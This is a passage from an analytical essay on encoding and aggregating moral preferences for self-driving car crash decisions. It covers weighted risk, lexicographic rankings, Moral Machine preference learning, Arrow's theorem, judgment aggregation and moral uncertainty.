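The other weights can move the point where the verdict flips. Suppose the planner also penalizes unequal risk, the three people are the only road users, and each death counts as a harm of 1. The fault discount applies to the average but not to the inequality penalty, and braking concentrates more risk on one person than the pavement does. If $w_B$ is the weight on average risk and $w_E$ the weight on inequality, the car brakes only when

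$$r > 0.5 + \frac{w_E}{w_B}$$

If inequality has at least half the weight of average risk, no permitted discount makes the car brake. Someone could ask for a 90% discount, get it, and still own a car that swerves onto the pavement. (The worst-harm term makes no difference here, because every option could kill someone.)

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the discount to future research and public deliberation. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) still uses weighted costs, training a driving program on a similar mix of average risk, equality and concern for the worst-off.

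Weights don't commit anyone to utilitarianism. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a score can include things a utilitarian would ignore, such as past misbehavior. But a weighted sum assumes that a large enough risk to one person can always outweigh a given risk to another, and that doubling a risk makes it twice as bad.

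### Prohibitions and priorities

Someone who rejects such trade-offs might instead ask for a prohibition on ever endangering a bystander. Every drive past a pavement endangers bystanders slightly, so the prohibition needs a threshold. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has one, called the maximum acceptable risk, which stops the car from overtaking a cyclist if that would be too dangerous and the car can wait behind. But if every path exceeds the threshold, the planner chooses among them by their risk costs. Every option in the three-way case would exceed any plausible threshold, so the prohibition has no effect in the kind of case its supporter probably had in mind.

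A lexicographic ranking compares options on the most important feature and uses the next one only to break a tie. Its priorities stay the same even when every option is terrible. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, give an example based on the Moral Machine. If children come first, then adults, then dogs, the car saves one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs. A hierarchical ranking can also combine features at one level, such as by counting all the humans first and using the number of children to break ties. Both groups contain five humans, so the car again saves the group with four children.

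Lexicographic rankings ignore how large differences are. George and Ozaki prove that the verdict stays the same if we replace every difference with "more" or "less". If the bystander's safety comes first, sparing the bystander a one-in-a-million risk matters more than sparing the crosser a 90% risk.

### Three people and their rankings

Three invented people, whom we call fault-first, outsiders-first and occupants-first, have different priorities for the car.

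| Person | What they compare first | What they compare next | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-first | Risk to the uninvolved bystander | Risk to the passenger, then to the crosser | Brake, barrier, pavement |
| Outsiders-first | Combined risk to everyone outside the car | Risk to the passenger | Barrier, pavement, brake |
| Occupants-first | Risk to the passenger | Combined risk to everyone outside the car | Pavement, brake, barrier |

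Fault-first puts the pavement last because it's the only option that endangers the bystander, and ranks braking above the barrier because the barrier endangers the passenger. Outsiders-first ranks the barrier first, the pavement second and braking last, because the combined risk to people outside the car is zero, 20% and 40% respectively. Occupants-first puts the barrier last because it endangers the passenger, and ranks the pavement above braking because the risk to people outside is lower.

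All three rankings are coherent. Each person compares the same numbers in the same order for every pair of options, so their preferences can't form a cycle. The preferences of the woman in the first section formed a cycle because she decided one pair by fault and the others by risk.

All three people also prefer braking to driving on. But fault-first would choose driving on over the barrier, because driving on doesn't endanger the passenger. If the brakes failed, fault-first's car would drive into the crosser, with a 90% chance of killing them, rather than put the passenger at a 30% risk. Fault-first might be appalled by that. If so, the strict order misstates their values, and weights would probably suit them better.

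Weights can reproduce all three rankings. The fault-first ranking, for example, results if the bystander's death counts as 2, the passenger's as 1 and the crosser's as 0.5. Braking then scores 0.2, the barrier 0.3 and the pavement 0.4. Discounting only the crosser's death would not produce this ranking, because the pavement ranks above the barrier unless the bystander's death counts for more than one and a half times the passenger's.

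A discount of between 25% and 50% produces the same ranking as occupants-first, even though it gives the passenger no special protection. The two views would give different rankings if the barrier were softer and the passenger's risk fell to 10%. Someone with a 40% discount would then choose the barrier, at 0.1 against 0.2 for the pavement and 0.24 for braking, while occupants-first would still put the barrier last. So a programmer can't work out what the car should do in other crashes just from how a person ranks the options in one.

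### When the answer is "I cannot say"

Some people can't rank all three options, and a partial order allows for that. The most cautious kind ranks one option above another only if it's at least as safe for everyone and safer for someone. In the three-way case, this puts braking above driving on and leaves the other pairs unranked. This avoids adding preferences the person doesn't have, but the car still needs some way to choose among the remaining options.

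A person can be unable to choose between two options without thinking them equally good. If braking and swerving onto the pavement were exactly tied, cutting the crosser's risk from 40% to 39% would make braking better. But someone torn between protecting the bystander and minimizing deaths would probably still be torn after that change.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people treat indecision as a tie. In the study, 62 people made 15 decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney, with the option of flipping a coin. Another 60 people had to choose a patient. The first group chose the coin about 30% of the time. If the coin meant a tie, splitting those answers evenly between the patients should have reproduced the second group's results. Instead, the more popular patients got 77% of the first group's votes and 83% of the second's.

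In one example, two patients differ only in that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favored the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin instead did so. A survey that forces a choice would record a strong preference that many people would rather not act on.

In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations of indecision on 106 people who had used the coin at least once, and no single explanation fitted everyone. The idea that people are undecided unless one option is better in every respect fitted nobody best, so the cautious partial order seems to leave undecided many choices that people are willing to make.

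Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a less cautious version. They add up a person's reasons for each option separately, giving totals $s^+$ and $s^-$. If both totals are tiny, the person is indifferent. If there are substantial reasons but they nearly balance, the person is in conflict:

$$|s^+ - s^-| < \tau\,(s^+ + s^-)$$

Here $\tau$ is the lead one option needs before the person can choose it, as a share of the total strength of their reasons. Suppose sparing the uninvolved gives someone a reason of strength 0.5 to brake, and minimizing deaths gives them a reason of strength 0.4 to take the pavement. Their reasons total 0.9, so with $\tau$ at 0.25 an option needs a lead of 0.225. Braking leads by only 0.1, so they can't say which to choose. Under an ordinary weighted sum, the car would brake because of that 0.1 lead.

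### Learning values from choices

Programmers can write a formula for a person's values themselves. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, wrote one formula for self-interest and another that also accounts for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. For each formula, they trained a version of the language model GPT-4o on the choices it implies in simple economic games, then tested both versions on dilemmas about self-driving cars. Both versions' answers favored saving more lives. The self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy a car that does so when family members would be riding in it, while the other version's answers stayed stable.

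Most people can't supply a formula, though. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about who should get a kidney. Many said that weighing the patients' features best described how they decided, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

Researchers therefore infer the weights from choices between pairs of options. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this for 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. They used a random-utility model, which assumes that a person gives each outcome a score, that the score varies a little at random, and that the person picks whichever outcome scores higher at that moment. If $x$ and $z$ list the features of two outcomes and $\beta$ lists the person's weights, then

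$$P(\text{choose } x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns $x$'s lead in average score into the probability that the person picks $x$. That probability is 50% with no lead, 84% with a lead of 1, and 98% with a lead of 2. A computer then searches for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

The model has 23 features, but a Moral Machine session has only 13 dilemmas. One feature, the total number of characters, is redundant because it's the sum of the counts of each character type. Even if each answer gave an exact equation relating the weights, 13 equations would leave at least nine of the other 22 undetermined. But each answer shows only which outcome scored higher, and some answers would change on another day.

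Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the average of about 14 answers per person may be too few. In a simulation with 10 features, they learned the weights of 20 imaginary voters and used them to predict which of five options the group would choose. The prediction was right 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92.4% after 100. Predicting one person's choice is probably harder, since individual errors partly cancel out in a group.

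They also mention later work that improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other people's answers help estimate each person's weights. That's reasonable for predicting a crowd, but less suitable for recording an unusual person's values, because it fills the gaps in their answers with what most people think.

Asking better questions may help more. A program can use a person's earlier answers to choose the next pair, a method called active learning. But in simulations by Keswani and colleagues, active learning sometimes did no better than asking random questions when the simulated person's values changed drastically or didn't fit the form the program assumed.

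Letting people answer "I cannot say" could also make learning faster. Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities and measured the error in the learned weights on a scale from 0 to 2. In one typical setting, the error was 0.16 after 100 forced choices and 0.014 after 100 questions that allowed indecision. An undecided answer helps because it shows that the reasons on each side are nearly balanced or hardly matter. However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real people might say "I cannot say" to avoid thinking.

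Forcing undecided people to answer did little damage on average but could do a lot in particular cases. When simulated people resolved their indecision by favoring whoever was most like them, the learned rule lost only 2.6% of the available value in a typical decision. Its worst mistake lost 39% of the most value at stake in any decision. A car's rule for crashes matters mainly in rare cases, so a low average loss is not very reassuring.

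### Testing one person's statements

George and Ozaki mainly study common ground between people, but they start with a test that works for one person. Given the person's statements of the form "I prefer this to that" and a chosen kind of ranking, the test is whether any ranking of that kind satisfies all the statements. If none does, the statements are inconsistent relative to that kind of ranking.

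Suppose someone makes two statements:

1. I'd rather the car braked, with a 40% risk to the crosser, than swerved, with a 20% risk to the bystander.
2. I'd rather it swerved, with a 1% risk to the bystander, than braked, with a 90% risk to the crosser.

No lexicographic ranking fits both statements. Putting the bystander's risk first would make the car brake in the second case, and putting the crosser's risk first would make it swerve in the first. The passenger's risk is zero in both cases, so it can't decide between braking and swerving. A hierarchical ranking that adds the risks together doesn't fit either, because swerving has the lower total risk in the first case.

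The person's two statements are reasonable, though, and weights can satisfy both. If the bystander's death counts as 3 and the crosser's as 1, braking has the lower expected harm in the first comparison (0.4 against 0.6), and swerving has the lower expected harm in the second (0.03 against 0.9). The person cares about amounts of risk, which lexicographic rankings can't represent.

Weights alone can't represent the person's values if they add a third statement, that they'd rather the car took the smaller risk when the first case's risks shrink to 4 and 2 in 100,000. Dividing both risks by ten thousand can't reverse a weighted comparison, but it can change a deontologist's verdict, as noted in the first section. This person's values have to be written in a form that combines weights with a threshold.

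A person can therefore fail the test because they contradicted themselves or because the programmer chose too simple a form. Only a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fails under every coherent ranking, and natural rules can produce cycles. For example, one person Keswani and colleagues interviewed put years of life gained first and considered dependents "only if the first factor is close."

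A similar rule for cars would be to take the lower risk, unless the two risks are within ten percentage points, in which case the person more responsible for the danger bears it. Suppose braking puts the crosser at 40% risk, hitting the barrier puts the passenger at 30%, and swerving onto the pavement puts a bystander at 20%. The crosser is the most responsible, the passenger slightly responsible and the bystander not at all. Under this rule, braking beats the barrier and the barrier beats the pavement, because the risks in each pair are within ten points and the more responsible person bears the danger. But the pavement beats braking, because its risk is twenty points lower. The rule therefore ranks the three options in a circle, even though it looks like a lexicographic ranking with a little common sense added.

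A computer can run the lexicographic test quickly even with many features. George and Ozaki prove that the problem is NP-complete for hierarchical rankings, so no known method is fast in every case. A computer can still try every ranking when the features are just three people's risks, but a long list of features could make the test too slow.

### What the written version leaves out

Context is hard to capture with a fixed weight. Half of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or weighted a feature differently depending on its value. Some cared about a patient's children only if the children were young. Programmers can add a rule for each exception, but the list of rules then grows, as Goodall described for crash rules.

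Two people can also choose the same weight for different reasons. Suppose both want a 60% discount for pedestrians who cross illegally. One wants to discourage people from stepping out because they know the car will stop, a concern that Geisslinger and colleagues share. The other thinks careless people are liable to the harm. Both want the car to brake for the adult with the phone. If a small child runs out instead, the second person drops the discount, and the first might drop it too, or might keep it so that parents take more care. A programmer who sees only "60%" in a file can't tell what either person would want.

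The car also needs a way to determine whether the crosser is at fault. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner calculates the area each road user could reach within the limits of physics and traffic law. If someone causes a possible collision outside the area they could legally reach, the planner treats them as responsible, although this tests whether they acted legally rather than whether they were at fault.

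Weights can at least handle doubt about fault, because the car can multiply the discount by the probability that the crosser was careless. Fault-first's strict order can't use a probability, so someone would have to choose a cutoff for treating the crosser as careless, and a tiny change in the evidence could then reverse the order.

Some values concern the whole pattern of a car's decisions. Flanigan and Si describe someone who cares mostly that benefits are shared equally and slightly about their own family. Whether equality favors one person in a given case depends on who benefited in the others, so under their model, this person's answers about single cases show only the slight preference for family. A program that learns from those answers adopts a rule that favors the family every time. Similarly, someone might want pedestrians and passengers to share the danger fairly over a year of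 driving, and asking them about single crashes would never reveal this.

People may also lack settled values to record. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their reasons. One had dismissed patients' working hours as irrelevant, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter." Others wanted more information, which they said might change their decision. A program that treats these changes of mind as random noise averages a person's first judgments with the better ones they reach later.

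Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities in words first, then using comparisons to work out how much each priority counts. This would let people mention fairness across many cases and give the programmer their reasons as well as their choices. But someone would still have to translate those words into mathematics, and Flanigan and Si note that even the person who said them may not know which translation is right.

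## Can many people's values be combined into one consistent judgment?

Fault-first, outsiders-first and occupants-first buyers each have a coherent ranking of the options in the three-way case, but a manufacturer that sells them all the same car needs a single ranking. The obvious way to get one is to let the buyers vote.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Here are their full rankings, including driving on without braking, which turns out to affect the votes.

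| Person | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-first | Brake | Drive on | Barrier | Pavement |
| Outsiders-first | Barrier | Pavement | Brake | Drive on |
| Occupants-first | Pavement | Brake | Drive on | Barrier |

If they compare the three serious options two at a time, every vote is 2–1:

- Braking beats the barrier, with votes from fault-first and occupants-first.
- The barrier beats the pavement, with votes from fault-first and outsiders-first.
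- The pavement beats braking, with votes from outsiders-first and occupants-first.

The group's preferences go in a circle even though no individual's do. The group can't name a best option, because whichever one it picks, two of the three people prefer another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

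A committee might try to settle the matter by voting between two options and then between the winner and the third. The option left out of the first vote wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides where the car goes. For example, if the committee first votes between braking and the pavement, the pavement wins and then loses to the barrier.

The option of driving on makes this worse. It beats the barrier 2–1, because the fault-first and occupants-first members both put the passenger's safety ahead of the crosser's. If the committee then votes between the barrier and driving on, it ends up with a car that doesn't brake, although all three members think braking would be better than driving on.

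### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a cleverer voting method would avoid this. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied every possible method that takes people's rankings and produces a ranking for the group. He wanted such a method to meet five conditions:

1. *Open to any preferences.* It works whatever coherent rankings people have.
2. *Always a ranking.* It produces a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
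3. *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.
4. *No dictator.* There is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
5. *Independence.* The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and two people, no method meets all five.

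The three-way case is enough to prove a simpler version of the theorem, for methods that treat all people alike and all options alike. Because of independence, such a method can use only the vote count when it compares two options, so every 2–1 vote must have the same effect. Ranking the majority's choice higher produces the cycle above, and ranking the minority's choice higher produces the same cycle in reverse, so every 2–1 vote must result in a tie. Braking then ties with the barrier and the barrier ties with driving on, so braking ties with driving on. This violates unanimity, because all three people prefer braking to driving on. Arrow's theorem goes further and rules out every method without a dictator, even one that gives some people more say than others.

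Each way out gives up one of the conditions.

| Condition given up | Possible method | Result in the three-way case |
|---|---|---|
| Open to any preferences | Use majority voting only where people's preferences line up | None, because these preferences don't |
| Always a ranking | Rank one option above another only if everyone agrees | Braking above driving on, and nothing else |
| Unanimity | Fix a ranking in advance and ignore the votes | Whatever that ranking puts first |
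| No dictator | Let one person decide | That person's favorite |
| Independence | Give points for each place in a ranking | Braking |

The points method is called the Borda count. With four options, each person's favorite gets three points, the second gets two, the third gets one and the last gets none. Braking wins with 6 points, followed by the pavement with 5, the barrier with 4 and driving on with 3. But braking's lead depends on where people rank driving on, which seems an odd reason to brake. If all three people had put driving on last, without changing how they ranked the other options, those options would have tied at 6 points each. Braking wins only because the fault-first and occupants-first people prefer driving on to hitting the barrier, and the fault-first person also prefers it to the pavement.

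Restricting preferences is more promising in some cases. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles if the options fit on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the preferences behind Condorcet's paradox don't fit this pattern. In the three-way case, each serious option is someone's least favorite of the three, so whichever one goes in the middle, somebody likes it less than both ends.

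Majority voting is better suited to choosing the speed at which a car approaches a crosswalk. Someone who thinks 20 miles an hour is ideal will probably prefer 25 to 30, and someone who thinks 30 is ideal will probably prefer 25 to 20. If everyone thinks this way, the middle person's favorite speed beats any other in a majority vote. So voting might work better for the everyday situations that Himmelreich cares about than for dramatic crashes.

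### Voting on the rules instead

People could also vote on rules that determine where the car goes. Suppose each of our three people votes to ban every serious option except their favorite, and all three vote to ban driving on. The bans on the pavement, the barrier and braking each pass 2–1. Each person's rules would allow the car one option, but the rules they adopt together forbid every option.

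*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) introduces this problem with a court of three judges. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge thinks the contract was valid but not breached. Another thinks the defendant's behavior would have breached the contract, but that the contract wasn't valid. The third thinks the contract was valid and breached. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but only one judge finds the defendant liable.

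The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but wins if the court votes directly on the conclusion. If the court decides all three questions by majority vote, its answers are inconsistent.

List and Pettit prove that this isn't just a quirk of majority voting. No method can do all of the following when the questions are connected in this way:

- accept any combination of views that are individually consistent
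- treat everyone's views alike
- decide every question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers

Voting on premises doesn't meet the third requirement, because nobody's vote on the conclusion counts. The group can therefore reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to make this sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a 2–1 majority, so voting on premises commits them to it.

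A panel that writes rules for cars would still have good reason to vote on principles, since it can't vote on every possible crash in advance. It should then test the principles on examples like the three-way case to see whether they lead to a verdict that every member rejects.

This paradox has an escape similar to Black's. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the paradox disappears if, roughly, people can be lined up in a single order so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end and those who say no are all at the other. Our three voters fail this test. Each is the only one to oppose one of the bans, so whoever stands in the middle opposes a ban that the people on both sides support.

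### Averaging a million people's weights

Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings. Arrow left out how strongly people prefer things because he thought we couldn't meaningfully add one person's utility to another's. If we can, then ranking options by their total utility avoids cycles.

The fault-first weights from the previous section are 0.5 for the crosser's death, 2 for the bystander's and 1 for the passenger's. Suppose the weight for the passenger's death is 0.5 under outsiders-first and 2 under occupants-first, and the weight for each other death is 1 under both. Multiplying these weights by the risks gives a badness score for each option.

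| Person | Brake | Pavement | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-first | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Outsiders-first | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Occupants-first | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The pavement has the lowest average, followed by braking and then the barrier. There is no cycle, because averages can always be put in order. But tripling fault-first's weights, which leaves its own ranking unchanged, makes the averages 0.47, 0.53 and 0.55, and the car brakes. The result depends on whose numbers are bigger, which is what worried Arrow.

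Noothigattu and colleagues used averaging to turn the Moral Machine's data into a system that could choose for a car. They did it in four steps:

1. They collected 18,254,285 choices between pairs of outcomes from 1,303,778 people.
2. They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices.
3. They averaged everyone's weights.
4. When the system faces a dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the one that a vote would choose.

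The 1.3 million models are averaged in advance because a car has only a split second to act in an emergency and can't run them all in that time. The system is meant only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and that the law doesn't settle.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule in the last step matters much less here than it normally would. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalizes an option for gaining support will accept the outcome with the highest average score. They also prove that with the Borda count and one other common rule, removing losing options never changes the winner. This avoids the odd result above, in which braking won or lost depending on where driving on was ranked.

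These results depend on the assumption that, after averaging, the public's votes can be modelled as if each outcome had a single score plus some random variation. The higher-scoring of any two outcomes then always wins a majority, so majorities can't form a cycle. No such scores could reproduce the votes of our three people, because braking would have to score higher than the barrier, the barrier higher than the pavement, and the pavement higher than braking. So averaging produces a consistent ranking even if the public's preferences are inconsistent.

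Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often this simplification changes the winner. In simulations, using the average weights gave the same winner as a Borda count of all the individual models up to 93.9% of the time. With the Moral Machine models, the two methods agreed in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases with two options, and in 95.1% with ten.

Cycles like the one in the three-way case are probably rare in Moral Machine dilemmas, at least among the models' predicted votes. The average scores never form a cycle, so if three majorities do, at least one of them must disagree with the scores. In the two-option test, the majority disagreed with the scores in 1.8% of pairs. If we draw sets of three options in the same way as the pairs, at most 5.4% of them (three times 1.8%) can contain a cycle.

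Whether those predictions match real people's votes is less certain. Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't check this, because nobody knows how all 1.3 million people would vote on a new dilemma. Their simulations aren't encouraging. With 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the learned models picked the right winner 74.6% of the time, and the Moral Machine model has more features and fewer answers to learn from. They expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people, which should hold for random mistakes but not for a bias that many people share.

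The scale problem also remains, because the size of a person's weights in this kind of model reflects how predictably they choose. People whose answers follow a simple pattern therefore pull the average further than people who waver, even though someone who agonizes over a hard case may care just as much about it.

### What happens to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object that averaging gives minorities less than their share. They imagine a population with a majority and a minority, in which everyone within each group has the same weights. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow of length 1 and the average as an arrow between them. The wider the angle $\theta$ between the two groups' arrows, the more choices they disagree about. If the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, the average arrow lies at an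 angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

The minority gets its way in a share $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputes. For a minority of 30%, this works out as follows.

| How often the two groups agree | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 26% |
| A third of the time | 21% |
| A sixth of the time | 13% |

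The minority loses influence as the groups disagree more, which is when it most needs influence. If the groups disagreed about everything, the minority would never get its way.

This assumes that people answer honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always exaggerate its views so that the average exactly matches what it wants. The minority can exaggerate too, but once neither side can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, because their clicks didn't control any cars. They might have more reason if a manufacturer announced that it would use the results.

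Feffer and colleagues consider taking the median of each weight instead of the average. That removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in their two-group population the majority then always wins, even if everyone is honest. One could instead pick a person at random and use their preferences. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. But a random draw could impose one person's eccentric views on everyone.

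*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) proposes sharing decisions among groups of voters over time. If 51% of voters always agree, ordinary voting gives them 100% of the decisions. Under the proposal, a group that makes up 20% of voters and always agrees should get at least 20% of the decisions. A group of the same size that agrees only half the time would be guaranteed half as many.

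They study three voting rules that provide versions of this guarantee. One requires everyone's preferences about all the decisions in advance, and another requires the number of decisions. Crashes can't be predicted, so only the third rule, Sequential Phragmén, could work for them. Roughly, each decision adds a load that the supporters of the chosen option share, and the rule picks the option whose supporters will end up with the smallest load. People who recently got their way therefore have to wait. If our three people faced the three-way case repeatedly, and each supported only their favorite option, the cars would take turns braking, hitting the barrier and swerving onto the pavement.

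Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine's data by training a separate model for each of 197 countries and having the models vote in 100 rounds of dilemmas. They chose dilemmas that divided the countries, because the models mostly agreed on random ones. They also trained one combined model on equal numbers of answers from every country. It made the same choice as ordinary voting in 84% of rounds, so its choices mostly matched the largest group's instead of blending everyone's views. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly among the countries. These results support Feffer and colleagues' worry, at least for contested dilemmas.

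However, taking turns makes more sense when people who lose one decision can win a later one. One of Chandak and colleagues' examples is a university department where a fifth of the staff want to hire in their own field and should get one hire in five. But a bystander who dies because it was the turn of the occupants-first view gains nothing if the next crash is decided in bystanders' favor. The cars would also fail the test of giving the same answer on different days, because they would treat identical situations differently. And because such crashes are rare, a manufacturer would have to keep one tally of turns for its whole fleet.

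### Looking for a middle ground

Instead of producing a full ranking, we could look for statements that don't directly contradict anyone. George and Ozaki call a set of such statements a middle ground if it meets five postulates:

1. Some possible ranking satisfies all the statements, but not every ranking does, so they are neither contradictory nor empty.
2. If everything people said is already consistent, the middle ground is equivalent to all of it put together.
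3. Each statement in the middle ground is compatible with every single statement that anyone made.
4. Each statement follows from what at least one person said.
5. No stronger set of statements meets the first four postulates.

In the previous section's example, a car could save either one adult and four children or two adults, three children and three dogs. Suppose one person prefers saving the first group and another prefers saving the second. Their statements conflict, but the second person may have chosen that group because of the dogs. A possible compromise is that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children without the dogs. This follows from the first person's view, and the second person could accept it.

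Sometimes there is no middle ground. Suppose one person says that saving the passenger alone is at least as good as saving both the passenger and the crosser, and another says the same about saving the crosser alone. The first cares only about the passenger and the second only about the crosser. They agree that saving both is better than saving neither, but every ranking satisfies that statement, and the first postulate excludes such statements. George and Ozaki prove that no other middle ground exists in cases with this structure.

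There can also be more than one middle ground. Suppose Ann would save a child rather than an adult, and a dog rather than a cat, while Ben would do the reverse in both cases. They must choose between saving the child and the dog or saving the adult and the cat. Ann's two statements together imply saving the child and the dog, and Ben's imply saving the adult and the cat. Under lexicographic rankings, both answers can belong to a middle ground. For example, Ben's statement that he'd save the adult over the child doesn't rule out saving the child and the dog, because the dog might matter most. The third postulate applies to each of his statements separately, so it doesn't rule out an answer that conflicts with the two taken together. George and Ozaki acknowledge this weakness and leave open whether a stricter version would give a single answer.

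The three-way case has several middle grounds for a similar reason. We can write the three people's rankings as lexicographic rankings in which fault-first puts the bystander's safety first, outsiders-first the crosser's, and occupants-first the passenger's. Fault-first and outsiders-first then both rank saving the bystander and the crosser at least as high as saving the passenger alone, and this doesn't contradict any single comparison that occupants-first makes. The same is true of saving the other two people rather than the bystander alone or the crosser alone. But these three statements can't all hold in one lexicographic ranking, because somebody's safety has to come first. Any middle ground must leave out at least one of them, and the postulates don't determine which.

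### Weighing moral theories

The disagreement might be easier to settle if we combined moral theories instead of people. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty give each theory a *credence*, which is the degree of confidence that it is right. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, use credences to represent the share of people who support each theory. If $c(t)$ is the credence in theory $t$ and $t(a)$ is how good that theory considers action $a$, the standard method picks the action with the highest expected score:

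$$E(a) = \sum_t c(t)\,t(a)$$

Suppose we have 60% credence in a consequentialist theory that gives each expected death a score of −1, and 40% in a deontological theory that gives braking 0 and steering at a bystander −1. Comparing only those two options in the three-way case, we get:

$$E(\text{brake}) = 0.6 \times (-0.4) + 0.4 \times 0 = -0.24$$

$$E(\text{pavement}) = 0.6 \times (-0.2) + 0.4 \times (-1) = -0.52$$

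So the car brakes. But this result depends on our assumption that steering at a bystander is as bad in one theory as a death is in the other. If we had given it a value of −0.2 instead, steering onto the pavement would have scored −0.20, and the car would have done that. The choice changes at −0.3, and neither theory provides a way to convert its values into the other's, so we can't use them to decide whether the value should be above or below that point.

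We could stretch both scales so that the gap between the best and worst option is the same in each. But with only two options, the theory with more credence would then determine the choice. Without a limit like this, a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine it instead. If we had 1% credence in a theory that scores steering at a bystander at −100, that theory alone would lower the pavement's score by a full point. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism.

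The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its credence. Chandak and colleagues suggest that their proportional voting rules could replace the parliament's bargaining. This avoids comparing the theories' scales, because the votes only record whether each option is acceptable under each theory, but it reintroduces the problem of taking turns.

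Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also depend on the situation. A theory that relies on predicting consequences deserves less weight when a machine has little time or computing power to predict them. They give each theory a reliability between 0 and 1 for each action, multiply its credence by that number, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

This can lead a machine to choose an option that every theory considers worse. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin, which many patients will need if a military blockade continues. The right room contains one unconscious patient. The robot uses two theories:

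- *Act utilitarianism* calculates the consequences of each action. It scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and has a credence of 0.6.
- *Two-level utilitarianism* follows a rule where one applies and calculates otherwise. It scores the left room 4 and the right room 3, and has a credence of 0.4.

The left room is the better choice under both theories. The robot's calculations are unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil give both theories a reliability of 0.1 in that room, which leaves the credences at 0.6 for act utilitarianism and 0.4 for two-level utilitarianism. In the right room, act utilitarianism still requires calculation, but two-level utilitarianism allows the robot to use a simple rule about saving lives, so its reliability is 1. The credences there become about 0.13 and 0.87.

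$$E(\text{left}) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.2$$

$$E(\text{right}) \approx 0.13 \times 0 + 0.87 \times 3 = 2.61$$

The robot goes right, which violates the weak Pareto principle. Without the adjustment, the right room would have scored only 1.2. Szabo and Modgil prove that a wide class of methods can violate the principle in the same way if context can shift the credences for each action freely enough.

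They see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, so they don't consider it a defect. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, each department admitted a higher share of women than of men, but the university overall admitted a lower share of women because more women had applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. In the robot's case, act utilitarianism, which gives low scores, has most of the weight in the left room, and two-level utilitarianism, which gives high scores, has most of the weight in the right room.

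The comparison explains how the reversal happens, but it's a poor reason to accept the result. To find out whether Berkeley's departments treated women unfairly, we should look at the admission rates within each department, because the overall rate also reflects which departments people applied to. By the same reasoning, we should look at what each theory recommends, and both recommend the left room.

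The robot's choice also depends on where each theory's scale starts. Suppose we add 1 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, giving the left room 2 and the right room 1. The left room still scores higher by the same margin, and if each theory had the same credence for both rooms, the change would not affect the decision. But with Szabo and Modgil's adjusted credences, the left room now scores 2.8 overall and the right room about 2.74, so the robot goes left. Unless a score of zero has a definite meaning in each theory, the robot's choice is partly arbitrary.

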